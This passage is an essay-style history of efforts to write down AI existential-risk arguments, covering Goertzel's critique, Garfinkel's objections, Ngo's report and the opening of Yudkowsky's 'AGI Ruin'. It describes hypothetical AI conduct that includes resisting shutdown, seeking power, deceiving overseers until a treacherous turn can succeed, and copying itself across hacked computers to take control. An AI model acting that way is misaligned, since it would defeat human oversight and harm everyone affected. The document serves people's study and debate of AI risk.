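# Efforts to write down AI risk arguments long held only in conversation

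## How the case for AI risk came to be argued mostly in conversation

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Since the early 2000s, a small circle of writers and researchers has argued that building one could kill everyone. They published part of their case in books, papers and essays. Much of the rest was an oral tradition, passed on in meetings, private documents, chats and comment threads without a full public statement. Two people later tried to write one. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, published *AGI safety from first principles* in September 2020, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been making the case for most of two decades, published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" in June 2022. To judge how well either text captured the oral arguments, readers need to know what was already in print and who had found it lacking.

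### The people and their writings

In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine clever enough to design a better machine starts a chain of ever more capable ones. Academics took little notice. The philosopher David Chalmers (2016), in an essay that first appeared in 2010, observed that the discussion had taken place largely outside universities, on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops of the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky had helped found the institute in 2000, and it later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The setting probably had a large influence on how the argument spread, since people on forums and at workshops have no referee asking them to write down every premise.

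Yudkowsky also wrote at length about AI risk. He contributed a chapter on AI to a 2008 book about global catastrophes, posted essays on the forum LessWrong, and debated the economist Robin Hanson on whether a single AI could race ahead of the rest of the world, a debate that MIRI (2013) published as a book. In the early 2010s the LessWrong series *AI Risk and Opportunity* recommended starting with three texts: the 2008 chapter, Chalmers's essay, and a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. The first book on the subject to become standard was *Superintelligence* (2014), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

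After that, a wider range of people wrote about AI risk. In 2016, a group that included researchers at AI labs published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which described the difficulties in terms that people who train AI systems would recognise. One of its co-authors, Paul Christiano, wrote an influential essay on the pace of AI progress in 2018 and another, "What Failure Looks Like", in 2019. The computer scientist Stuart Russell published his book *Human Compatible* the same year.

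AI Impacts' *List of sources arguing for existential risk from AI* (2022) suggests how thin the written record was. The list, which its main author Katja Grace marked as incomplete, has 19 entries. Thirteen of them first appeared before 2020, about half of those in 2019. One of the thirteen is a parody, and another is a comment that Wei Dai, a regular on LessWrong, left on someone else's post.

### The basic concepts

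The printed and spoken arguments for AI risk share a small vocabulary. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend. In the usual example of failure, the owner of a paperclip factory tells a superintelligent machine to maximise paperclip production, and the machine takes over the world's resources to turn them into paperclips. The Oxford researcher Ben Garfinkel retold this example to an audience in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018).

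The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. It is a reply to the common first reaction that a very intelligent machine would see that a goal like making endless paperclips is silly. The machine could understand that people find the goal pointless and still pursue it. The thesis concerns only what is possible, not how likely a particular way of building AI is to produce any given goal.

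Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival. A machine trying to cure a disease and one trying to win at chess would both do better with more computers, and both would fail if someone switched them off. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini describe the argument based on this claim as one of two influential arguments for catastrophic risk. They call it the Problem of Power-Seeking, and it has three steps: AI systems might seek power, they might obtain it, and catastrophe could follow.

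In some versions of the argument, the AI that people build will probably grab resources because most goals a mind could have would lead it to do so. Garfinkel criticised this inference in an interview released by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and presented with a summary in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He pointed out that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open. With 100 windows, each open or shut, only one of the 2^100 arrangements has every window shut, yet manufacturers choose that one. The outcome depends on whether the process that picks the design favours harmless results, so anyone who still expects danger has to say something about how people actually make AI systems.

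Developers train AI systems with an automatic procedure that repeatedly adjusts a neural network so that it scores better on some target. Outer alignment means choosing a target that captures what the developers want. A cleaning robot scored on how little dirt its camera sees can get a perfect score by covering the camera. Inner alignment means getting the trained system to pursue the target at all. A game-playing program that practises only on levels where a coin lies at the far right may learn to run right, and will then run past the coin when someone moves it.

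Distributional shift is a difference between the situations an AI was trained on and those it later encounters, as when a driving system trained on dry roads has to drive in snow. For AGI, the feared shift is in the system's power. It has no chance of escaping human control during testing but later gains one, so good behaviour in tests may be poor evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let its operators correct it or shut it down. A corrigible assistant halfway through reorganising a company's files stops when someone tells it to. If instrumental convergence holds, a capable system with a goal of its own has a reason to resist, because stopping would leave the goal unmet.

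Takeoff speed is how fast AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a fast takeoff, one system improves itself over days or months while no other system comes close to matching it. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be very fast by historical standards.

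### Print falls behind the talk

The published and private cases for AI risk differed on takeoff speed. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Tom Adamczewski, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, examined which conclusions in *Superintelligence* depended on a sudden jump in capability. He found three: that a single AI could gain a decisive lead over everyone else, that people could not solve alignment by trial and error, and that an AI might behave well while weak and turn on its makers once it is strong (the "treacherous turn"). On the last point, a reader who summarised the piece explained that if progress were gradual, weaker systems would presumably try to deceive people first and fail, and people would notice.

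By 2019 several prominent people no longer based their case on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Christiano and Grace argued that misaligned AIs spreading gradually through the economy could still leave human values with little influence over the future, though Adamczewski thought they were undecided on whether this counted as an existential risk. Other people worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition eroding what people value. Adamczewski remarked that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than the old ones, and that it was often unclear which of them motivated the people working on AI risk. A funder or student who read the most thorough book on the subject could come away with an argument that many of those people had since dropped.

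People were discussing the change before it appeared in print. In a 2020 question thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, which serves a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, one participant recalled that staff at key organisations were already saying in the summer of 2017 that something else had replaced the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model" of AI risk. This was about half a year before Christiano's essay on takeoff appeared. The same participant remembered people poring over brief, cryptic remarks heard third-hand from some presumed authority. For a while there was a rumour that "people at OpenAI had short timelines", meaning that they expected AGI soon, but nobody seemed sure who these people were or how soon they meant.

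Memories of that period conflict. Garfinkel, who hosted the thread *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, recalled a strong feeling a few years earlier that the risk was very high and AGI likely to arrive suddenly. The participant who described 2017 had no such memory, and thought the main positions had been visible in public writing since 2016. Another contributor sided with Garfinkel. All three were close to the discussions and were recalling them only three or four years later, so their disagreement is a reason for some caution about any account of what "everyone" used to say.

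Much of the argument took place in private documents. A LessWrong user asked, in *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs?*, why AI safety drafts shared by invitation often drew ten times as many comments as a typical post on the Alignment Forum, a public site for technical work. Many of the commenters almost never wrote in public, and much of what they wrote was lost because the draft's author disagreed with it or had no room for it.

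Respondents said that people who represent an organisation don't want an offhand thought on the record, and that authors like to choose their critics and make their mistakes in front of friends. One contributor thought it a sensible division of labour for a small group to refine early work before its author vouched for it in public. The user who had asked the question said that the system also shut people out. That user had seen a couple of important unpublished drafts only after hearing of them by accident and asking for an invitation.

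Another reply in the thread said that among people who knew the writer well, a comment that AIs might carry out some complicated sequence of actions needed no qualification. In public, the writer had to qualify the same comment so that strangers would not take it for a firm forecast, and polishing a comment took three to five times as long. Published texts are therefore likely to differ in tone from private talk even where the beliefs are identical.

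### Who complained, and when

One detailed early complaint comes from Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI himself. He had held the title of Director of Research at Yudkowsky's institute and was still one of its advisers. In an October 2010 essay, which IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies) carried on its site, he discussed what he called the institute's "Scary Idea": that anyone who built an advanced AGI without something like a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on related topics and had found no clear logical argument for the idea anywhere. So he pieced one together from discussions and online material, with four premises:

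- A mind drawn at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon drift into having little respect for them.
- Past a certain level an AGI is fairly likely to improve itself very rapidly, and people could do little to stop it.
- Unless it began from a provably safe design, such a takeoff would very probably produce a system with no respect for humans' right to exist.

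Goertzel granted that the conclusion made sense if one accepted the premises. He found the first premise reasonably plausible and had much less sympathy for the others. He said that when he asked the institute's supporters for a formal, systematic statement of the argument, they usually answered that it was very complex and that nobody who knew it had had time to spell it out. At least one LessWrong reader found this complaint strange and gave the argument in a few lines, adding a step missing from Goertzel's version, that the AI's goals would become fixed during the takeoff and nobody could change them afterward. That a defender and a critic wrote out different versions of the argument rather supports Goertzel's point.

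Newcomers complained the same year. The LessWrong post *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (SIAI was the institute's abbreviation at the time) drew more than 500 comments. Its author asked, "What do you expect me to do, just believe Eliezer Yudkowsky?" A follow-up that November was titled *What I would like the SIAI to publish*. In 2011 a participant in the question thread *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?* asked the institute to publish something slightly different, the reasons behind each of its major strategic decisions.

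*Superintelligence* met much of the 2010 complaint, since after 2014 there was a long, careful argument that anyone could buy and criticise. But in a 2018 talk, Garfinkel said that the writing on AI accidents that could end civilisation still consisted mostly of that book and Yudkowsky's essays. Most of it predated the rise of deep learning, the kind of training behind modern AI. It relied on abstract concepts and toy examples, and hardly any sceptical expert had answered it point by point. He added that he believed many more arguments were "inside people's heads and currently unpublished", but that he could not say how good those were.

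A sympathetic reply, *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, more or less confirmed this. Its author claimed to have a very good "internal map" of the paths the argument could take and the objections people raise, and wanted someone to clarify and strengthen the case.

Garfinkel made the point more sharply in his 80,000 Hours interview, recorded about a year before its release in July 2020. He mostly disagreed with the arguments that people had worked out in full, while the ones he found more sympathetic consisted largely of a couple of recent blog posts. He would not feel comfortable advocating millions of dollars of spending, or large numbers of career changes, if the whole case depended on those posts. In the question thread, Wei Dai objected to any suggestion that nobody had noticed the flaws before, citing his own posts and comments on LessWrong. Garfinkel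 replied that he had not meant to suggest this, and that Hanson and Grace had written good critiques more than a decade earlier. The disagreement seems to me mostly about where criticism has to appear before it counts, since a newcomer is unlikely to find a comment on LessWrong even though it is public.

Ngo belongs among the complainers too, since he opened *AGI safety from first principles* by calling recent work "scattered and brief".

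A handful of people have complained first-hand, from 2010 onwards, that the case for AI risk had not been properly written down. Apart from a newcomer in 2010, most were insiders or close to it, and Garfinkel and Adamczewski worked at Bostrom's own institute. The evidence that outsiders looked for a proper written case around 2020 and found none is much weaker. Some of it is second-hand. In the preamble to "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky mentions people who were upset with him for not starting with the points they thought most important, but he names none of them. One reader also recalled in 2026 that young people outside the San Francisco Bay Area first met all the arguments in one place in 2022. By then Ngo's report had been free to read online for well over a year and *Superintelligence* had been in bookshops for eight years, so this recollection is better evidence that the existing texts had failed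 to reach such readers than that there were none.

### Four questions for a written version

A written version is faithful here if it matches the conversation in four respects, and it can do well on some and badly on others.

By 2019, people's arguments for AI risk ranged from the sudden jump in AI capabilities described in *Superintelligence* to gradual loss of control, misuse and war. A text that covered only the first would have missed much of what people were saying.

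Goertzel could list the premises of the Scary Idea, but he could not find a careful argument for most of them anywhere. A list of conclusions would not have helped him, because he was missing the reasons behind them.

A written version of these arguments could misstate how confident their proponents were. Garfinkel agreed with another participant in his thread that people had often underestimated how uncertain and optimistic prominent members of the community were. A text that sounded more certain than its sources would make that mistake worse, and one with a hedge in every sentence could hide how alarmed some of them were.

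People in the field also disagreed with one another, so anyone writing down what "the field" believed would first have had to decide whose views to include. The participant who remembered 2017 had shared an office for months with people whose opinions on AI risk seemed badly wrong, without ever raising the subject with them. The same participant described the range of opinion within the Future of Humanity Institute alone as arguably extreme.

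## AGI Safety from First Principles: the argument as Richard Ngo wrote it in 2020

Richard Ngo began *AGI safety from first principles* as a summary of other people's arguments. He thought the early work on AI risk fitted modern machine learning poorly, and that the newer work was too short and scattered to replace it. He explains at the start that as the summary grew, it increasingly represented his own views rather than anyone else's. The finished report covers the standard ideas but takes no earlier claim for granted.

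Ngo first circulated a draft of *AGI safety from first principles* as a Google Doc, and later published many of the comments on it as *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*. The public version began to appear on the Alignment Forum on 28 September 2020. It has six parts and about 15,000 words, and Ngo wrote it mainly for people who already knew the basics of machine learning. He had recently left full-time technical safety research for a PhD in which he could examine arguments like these, which he considered more valuable and more neglected work.

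Ngo claims in half a sentence of his introduction that modern machine learning makes the older ideas less relevant, but he gives no reason there. One early reader asked why this should be true of the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence, the treacherous turn and Goodhart's law (a measure tends to stop being a good one once people optimise for it), and proposed Facebook's feed-ranking algorithm as a test case. Another reader suggested a reason, which was that no known training method seemed able to produce a machine that cares only about paperclips, even if somebody wanted one. Ngo's own reason appears later, in his discussion of goals. The older examples start after someone has given a machine its goal, and he thought that with machine learning, how the machine gets its goal was what needed explaining.

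### The second species argument

Ngo calls his argument the second species argument. Humans control the world more than any other species does because their intelligence lets them organise large societies and use advanced technology. AIs will eventually surpass people at both. If those AIs don't want to obey, humanity could become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth and lose its say over the future. Stuart Russell had called the same idea the gorilla problem.

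Ngo found the argument plausible but thought that it relied on vague concepts, so he split it into four claims. He defends the view that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that all of them will come true:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned with human ones, meaning that they aim at outcomes people don't want and compete with what people do want.
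4. The development of such AIs would lead to them gaining control of humanity's future.

Ngo asks throughout what sort of system people are likely to get when they train one, the question Ben Garfinkel had criticized the classic arguments for leaving out. Unlike Ben Goertzel's version of the "Scary Idea", Ngo's list has no premise about a mind drawn at random from all possible minds.

### How AIs could outgrow human intelligence

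Ngo starts by defining intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks, a definition he takes from Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Ngo treats the motivation to use this ability separately, under the second premise.

A system can become good at many tasks in two ways. In what Ngo calls the task-based approach, developers train it for each task separately, much as engineers had to design a new appliance for every use of electricity. The programs that played Go, StarCraft and Dota at the time were trained this way. In the generalisation-based approach, a system learns skills on some tasks and then uses them on quite different ones, with little or no further training. OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word of a text, and the model then beat earlier systems at many other language tasks. People generalise this way too, since neither evolution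 nor childhood trains anyone to run a company.

Ngo regards the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, and expects the first to work well wherever data is plentiful, perhaps well enough to automate most of the work in medicine, law and mathematics. He doubts that it would produce a good chief executive. A chief executive's decisions depend on the company's industry, its culture, its rivals and the government, and nobody can simulate all of that well enough to generate training data. There are also too few real chief executives to learn from, since reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) often takes billions of steps even for much simpler tasks. So he expects AIs that generalise to become good chief executives first.

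Some people have suggested that general intelligence needed special conditions, such as a social "arms race" among our ancestors. Ngo answers that developers could recreate most such conditions in an artificial training environment. He concludes that AGI is very likely to come eventually, but he doesn't say when, and the rest of his argument doesn't depend on the date.

Ngo calls an AI superintelligent only if it can do better than all of humanity could if everyone coordinated without help from other advanced AI. He thinks it is hard to deny that such a system is possible in principle. Transistors pass signals about four million times faster than neurons do, so an AGI with no other advantage could do years of human thinking in minutes or hours. A neural network could also be far larger than a brain. And evolution has had little time to select people for skills such as mathematics, so there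 are easy improvements left for a designer to find.

More computing power, better algorithms and more data already drive AI progress. Ngo adds three causes that he expects to matter much more as AIs approach and pass the human level. The first is replication. Training an AGI would cost many times more than running a copy of it, so whoever had one could soon run many copies, which could split up problems that no single copy could solve. Ngo thinks superintelligence would probably arrive as this kind of "collective AGI" rather than as a single machine. The second is that the copies could learn from one another, as people have done over the ten thousand years in which civilisation grew. The third is recursive improvement, in which AGIs improve the training of their successors, which do the same for theirs.

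Ngo thinks older accounts of recursive improvement, in which one AI rewrites its own source code, are misleading for neural networks, because nearly all of their ability comes from training. An AGI that edited its own network directly would be much like a surgeon trying to make a patient smarter by operating on the brain. It would more likely change its design or training procedure and then retrain, and a shortage of computing power could slow that down.

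Ngo also argues that before retraining, an AGI that wanted to keep its present goals would have to be sure that the new training would not alter them. That would require solving many of the problems that safety researchers are working on, which made him more optimistic that people could solve them before a misaligned AGI began to improve itself. Several readers objected. One said that by this reasoning, anything an AGI wanted to do would become easier for humans, even building a time machine that dispenses sweets. This misses Ngo's point that a hard problem would delay the AGI too. Two other objections seem better. An AGI that is a much better researcher than people are could solve the problem before they do, and an AGI that never thought to worry about its future goals would not wait at all.

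### What makes a system pursue goals

A very intelligent machine would be dangerous in the way Ngo fears only if it gained power over people. He considers three ways this might happen. The machine might seek power as a means to some other goal, want power for its own sake, or gain power without aiming to, like a program that trades shares very well but doesn't understand how its trades affect society. He focuses mostly on the first, which involves instrumental convergence.

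Ngo accepts instrumental convergence but draws a narrower conclusion from it. Extra resources help an agent only if its goals are large enough to use them, and the danger arises only if the agent keeps pursuing those resources when this leads to extreme outcomes. He distrusts the common intuition that AGIs would behave this way, which people form because they save money and seek influence themselves and can imagine doing it better if they were cleverer. Evolution gave people a direct drive towards power, so it is hard to tell how much of their striving comes from reasoning about distant goals. Humans took over the planet without a centuries-long plan, through many individuals who invented a slightly better tool or explored a little further. An AGI might have modest goals, goals that consist of following rules, or even no goals of its own, like a calculator.

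To judge which of these is likely, Ngo needs an account of what it means for a system to have a goal, and he finds three existing accounts unsatisfactory. Economists and decision theorists describe an agent as maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average of its scores for possible outcomes. But some utility function fits practically any behaviour, so the description rules out almost nothing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires whenever this helps to predict its behaviour. That works only for someone who already has an idea of what the system's goals would be, which nobody has for a new kind of AI. Evan Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimiser by its inner workings, as a system that searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented" inside it. Ngo likes this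 approach best, but asks what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly.

His own proposal is a list of six abilities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

- Self-awareness: the system's picture of the world includes itself. A very good model of physics might lack this.
- Planning: it considers a wide range of plans. A question-answering system might consider only plans for breaking a question into smaller ones.
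- Consequentialism: it chooses actions by their results. People do so only in part, since they also keep to moral rules.
- Scale: its choices take account of effects that are far away or a long time off.
- Coherence: its parts work towards the same goals. An undecided person lacks this, and so does a group whose members want different things.
- Flexibility: it revises its plans when circumstances change.

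A satellite navigation system has a little of the third ability, because it reroutes drivers around congestion. Ngo says that an AGI, as traditionally conceived, has all six. Such a system still might not seek power, because its goal could be to remain subordinate to people.

Training might not produce all six abilities. Ngo's underlying view is that agency develops only if training selects for it, rather than simply emerging from high intelligence. He cites Moravec's paradox, that tasks which are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. If it holds here, an AI that does scientific research could be easier to build than one with goals and desires, which humans had long before they did science. He could imagine language models improving until they answered questions that no human can, without having any of the six abilities, much as the human visual system does very useful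 work with hardly any goals of its own.

Ngo also gives reasons to expect AGI to be agentic. One way to build an AGI is to train it in a rich simulated world, where agents that consider the distant effects of their actions will generally do better. Competition with other agents would further favor this kind of thinking. Companies would also have a reason to prefer more agentic systems, which are more useful on broad tasks. For example, an AI that wants its users to understand the world would serve them better than one that just answers their questions accurately.

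Training tasks are small compared with the world, so Ngo also has to explain how an AI could acquire large-scale goals. He again relies on generalisation. Evolution never selected people for caring about what happens several centuries from now, yet some people devote their lives to it. Similarly, an AI that is always rewarded for gathering resources in a small environment might learn the goal of amassing as many as possible, and keep that goal in a much larger environment. Developers would probably encourage larger-scale goals, because an AI chief executive, for example, has to think years ahead.

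Readers argued about this part more than any other. One asked how Ngo could leave out the classic example in which someone gives an AI the goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, and the AI turns the solar system into a computer to do it. Ngo replied that the example doesn't explain what it means to "give an AI a goal". Suppose developers reward a system whenever it solves a mathematical problem, and it never has a chance to seize more computers during training. It could end up with the goal of solving problems by any means, or of solving them only by thinking, and developers could not tell which from its behaviour in training.

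He compared the second case to someone who wants a coffee. Ordering ten coffees would slightly raise the chance that at least one arrives, but most people never think of it because their goal is simply to get a coffee. An AI's goals might all be of this everyday kind. Ngo said he was pretty uncertain which kind training would produce by default, and that the limited kind seemed more natural for tasks like running a particular factory. He also conceded that "large-scale" was perhaps a bad term for what he meant. His answer is a good criticism of the older example, but it weakens his own second premise, which requires at least some AGIs to have unlimited goals.

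Another reader, who had been working on the same question, said that Ngo's definition hid rather than removed the difficulty he had found in Hubinger's. Ngo replied that he was unsure how much his version improved on the earlier one. A third reader observed in a long commentary that someone could use an AI without goals as part of a system that has them. For example, a mediocre share-trading program could query a superintelligent question-answering system for its next move, and the two together would act much like a superintelligent trader. If that is right, the second premise could come true even if training alone never produced a highly agentic AGI.

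One participant asked whether Garfinkel's similar objection had inspired this part, and Ngo thought it hadn't. He had mostly been looking for a better definition of agency, one that could describe a highly agentic system without large-scale goals. The two men reached the objection separately, which is mild evidence for it, though they moved in the same circles.

### How training could produce the wrong goals

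Ngo's third premise uses a narrow definition of alignment from Paul Christiano, under which an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. The definition excludes harm an AI causes through incompetence. It also leaves aside which moral theory or political authority an AI should follow. Ngo thought broader definitions mixed technical problems with ethical and political ones.

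Ngo expects an AGI to understand perfectly well what people want. His central worry is that it may not care, because its training gave it other motives. This differs from the danger many people know from stories, in which a machine takes an instruction too literally.

Ngo had several reasons for thinking this reasonably likely. Human desires are complex, and people often can't tell good behaviour from bad well enough to reward the right thing. Different goals may also lead to the same behaviour in training, and it is hard to devise examples that would distinguish them. Influence might be useful in many training tasks, in which case training would reward wanting it. Interpretability research, which tries to read what a neural network is computing from its internals, might reveal a bad motive, but he expected it to be very difficult.

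Ngo prefers not to treat outer and inner alignment as two separate tasks. He sees the training target as one of several tools, like the choice of training environment, for shaping how a system thinks and what motivates it. On this view, a target that doesn't describe human values could still be a good one if training on it produced a system with good motives, and even a perfect description of those values would not guarantee safety.

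When *AGI safety from first principles* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2020, Ngo added a list of its more novel claims. One is that the likelihood of inner misalignment depends on whether goals such as acquiring resources are present during training, and on how complex they are compared with the target the developers chose. Suppose that developers train an assistant on thousands of tasks and that extra computing time helps with nearly all of them. "Get more computing time" is much simpler to learn than "do what this user would approve of", and through most of the training it would earn about as much reward. If the assistant never has a chance to acquire computing time, training can't reward it for doing so. In principle, developers could test this on systems much weaker than an AGI.

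### Whether people would keep control

Even very intelligent AIs with bad goals might fail to take over. Ngo doubts that one modern person, sent back to the Stone Age with only present-day knowledge, could conquer it. People in power usually act when they see their position eroding, and they may find solutions that nobody can think of while the threat is still abstract. But coordination and new technology gave humans control of the planet, and both would favour the AIs if they were much better at them.

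Ngo sorts the disasters that other writers have described into two types. In the first, from Christiano, AIs gradually gain influence within the existing economy as people hand over companies and institutions to them, until humans could no longer recover if the AIs all failed at once. In the second, from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, a single AI makes technological breakthroughs largely on its own and uses them to take power. This would require AI progress fast enough to concentrate that much power in one place. In the part of *AGI safety from first principles* on control, Ngo doesn't choose between the two types, but considers four factors that would affect how well people could cope with either.

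Ngo first discusses takeoff speed. The best game-playing programs had gone quickly from strong amateur play to superhuman play after long development, which is some evidence for a short takeoff. Ngo thinks the most important factor in the longer run is how much each improvement helps to produce the next. If an AGI's intelligence increases by δ, the intelligence of the best successor it can design might increase by more or less than δ. For simplicity, suppose each gain is the same multiple k of the one before, so the gains are δ, kδ, k²δ and so on. If k is one half, the gains shrink and their total never exceeds 2δ. If k is one and a half, the tenth gain is about 38 times the first.

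Yudkowsky had used human evolution to argue for explosive AI progress. He argued that evolution did not need ever longer periods to produce further gains in hominid intelligence, and that humans have never been able to use the gains from their inventions to make their brains faster or larger, as an AI could. Ngo considered this a strong argument that progress will eventually become much faster than it is now, but he was much less sure when, since the effect might be small until AIs were already superintelligent. He also gave three reasons to doubt a sudden jump: many researchers will be competing to build general abilities into AI and will improve at it gradually, the supply of computing power grows fairly smoothly, and technologies have seldom advanced in leaps. All these arguments are compatible with continuous, accelerating progress.

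Transparency matters because people could switch off a system in time if they could see that it was planning treachery. Researchers can read and change every connection in a neural network, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But AI designs may change so fast that last year's methods for understanding them stop working. Developers could also reward a system for explaining itself, or choose designs that are easier to understand, though Ngo strongly suspected that such designs would perform worse. Weaker AIs might also reveal their intentions by trying to deceive people too early, but Ngo did not think that people could count on this. An AI that understands what treachery is may also understand that it can't yet succeed, in which case people would get no warning until a later AI expected to succeed.

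How people deploy AGIs also matters. The time traveller is in one place, travels slowly and can easily get hurt, whereas a misaligned superintelligence with internet access could buy or hack enough computers to run thousands of copies of itself. Developers could keep an AGI on secure hardware and allow it only approved actions, such as answering questions, but judging by the market in 2020, Ngo thought it more plausible that almost everyone would have an AGI assistant on their phone.

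Ngo's last factor is coordination, and he was not hopeful about it. Governments had failed to deal adequately with global warming, even though it is well documented and gets worse slowly. The danger from AGI is harder to model, and safety would cost companies money in the short term. He thought coordination would be much easier if AI took decades to pass human level and weaker systems misbehaved in ways everyone could see.

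One reader thought it was a mistake to picture humans on one side and AIs on the other. The reader predicted that people would enlist AGIs as allies against other people, rush to deploy them, remove their constraints and give them extra resources, since each side would assume that its rivals were doing the same. Ngo had warned against relying on cooperation, but the reader expected active conflict, which would make the fourth premise more likely than Ngo's account suggests.

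Ngo thought the realistic aim was to reach the point where aligned AIs are much better than people at safety research and their work is used to design their successors. He did not think researchers had to find a way to align arbitrarily intelligent machines.

### How sure Ngo was

In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo ranks his four premises by how confident he is in each, assuming the earlier ones hold. He is most confident in the first, followed by the fourth, the third and the second. He gives no numbers, but someone who shared his ordering might assign 90 per cent to the first premise, 60 to the second, 70 to the third and 80 to the fourth. The chance that all four are true would then be about 30 per cent, so a person can think each premise more likely than not and still doubt the conclusion.

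The weakest premise in the argument is the second, that AGIs will pursue large-scale goals of their own. Ngo worried that his arguments about goals relied too heavily on comparisons with humans, but he saw no good way to avoid them. People expect AGI to be important because of what intelligence did for humans, and it did so much only because humans also had a relentless drive to survive and thrive. Much of the second premise therefore depends on a single case, that of humans.

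Ngo thinks the argument should be taken seriously even by people who doubt it. Borrowing a comparison from Russell, he asks readers to imagine a message from space announcing that aliens will land within the next century. The message may be a hoax and the aliens may be friendly, but humanity should still prepare. But in a footnote he says it is misleading to claim, as some people do, that AI safety should be a major priority even if the chance of catastrophe is much less than 1 per cent, since most safety researchers put the chance much higher. If it really were that low, he adds, people would probably need to clear up some basic confusion before they could usefully work on the problem.

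### Judging the text by the four questions

Ngo includes most of the main arguments for an AI takeover that were in circulation by 2019, and he gives the gradual and sudden versions comparable space, which was an advance on *Superintelligence*. He mentions misuse and harmful changes in the structure of society only briefly, in the conclusion. One of the two failures described in Christiano's 2019 essay, in which AIs seek influence, becomes one of Ngo's two main types of disaster. He counts the other, in which society slowly goes wrong by optimising for what it can measure, among the structural harms, and he is inclined not to give those much credence until someone has explored them more thoroughly. Several prominent people worried about this slow failure, but Ngo's text includes little of their argument.

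Ngo's main strength is in giving reasons. He argues for each premise, as Goertzel had wanted somebody to do, and usually gives the case against it too. It is harder to tell how well his reasons match the ones people had been giving in conversation, because he changed the standard arguments. He replaced the self-rewriting machine with retraining, put conditions on instrumental convergence and merged outer with inner alignment. The list of novel claims on the Effective Altruism Forum helps separate new arguments from old ones, but the introduction on the Alignment Forum has no such list.

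Ngo calls the second species argument "plausible", speaks of a "significant chance", and says that some key premises have "big question marks" around them. These phrases describe his own confidence. He says very little about anyone else's beyond the footnote, and "much higher" than 1 per cent could mean 5 or 95. He also seems to have chosen a calm tone deliberately. One reader complained that "safety" was too mild a word for the title, since it also covers self-driving car crashes, and proposed alternatives with "extinction" in them. Ngo replied that the word would use up "weirdness points", because even people in the field seldom used it. Someone judging by his prose might well underestimate how worried people in the field were.

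Ngo states at the outset of "AGI Safety from First Principles" that the views are his own, but one reader wrote that it felt like the full explanation of AI risk they would have written themselves, given a huge amount of time. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of the field's research, considered it a good updated case for AI risk and sufficient to show that humanity had work to do, but said he would have made somewhat different points. He struggled to see why Ngo dwelt on copying and cultural learning. Ngo explained that humans became smart through cultural evolution and that the standard arguments ignored this.

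Shah's draft summary also described the case as made "without relying on other people's arguments". Ngo asked him to change the phrase because people had obviously made a number of these arguments before, though Ngo had taken none of them for granted. As a result, a newcomer in 2020 could read a careful case for AI risk and still not know how much of it other researchers believed.

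## AGI Ruin: the 43 reasons Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2022

Richard Ngo spent most of his report asking whether AGI would be dangerous at all. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, published on LessWrong on 5 June 2022, treats that question as settled. It lists 43 reasons why people are not on course to survive AGI, most of which respond to hopes that people will survive.

### Why Yudkowsky published a list he disliked

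In the preamble to *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky explains that he had tried and failed several times to write a well-organised list. People came to him with different ideas about how humanity might survive, and each wanted a different point answered first. He eventually published "a poorly organized list of individual rants" rather than publish nothing.

Publishing the list seemed to Yudkowsky "marginally more dignified", an allusion to his April 2022 post that measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, and on a log scale every doubling of the odds counts the same. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent therefore counts about as much as raising it from 50 to 67 per cent, so someone who thinks the chance is tiny can still find plenty worth doing.

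At the time, MIRI was trying to publish more of what its staff believed. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares felt that their own alignment research had failed, and they knew of no new direction promising enough to take up. Another colleague explained that MIRI now thought humanity was more likely to survive if the wider community talked more candidly. MIRI had released one draft from 2017 almost unedited, after repeatedly failing to produce a revision that anyone there was happy with. MIRI's *July 2022 Newsletter* (2022) counts the institute among the researchers who are not succeeding at preventing a catastrophe.

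Yudkowsky's tone was deliberate too. When a reader said that insulting people who might help was counterproductive, Yudkowsky answered that he had been politer for a fair number of years, and people had nodded along and gone on living their lives. He didn't expect the new tone to work either, but he preferred to fail in a different way.

### What he assumes, and how little he asks for

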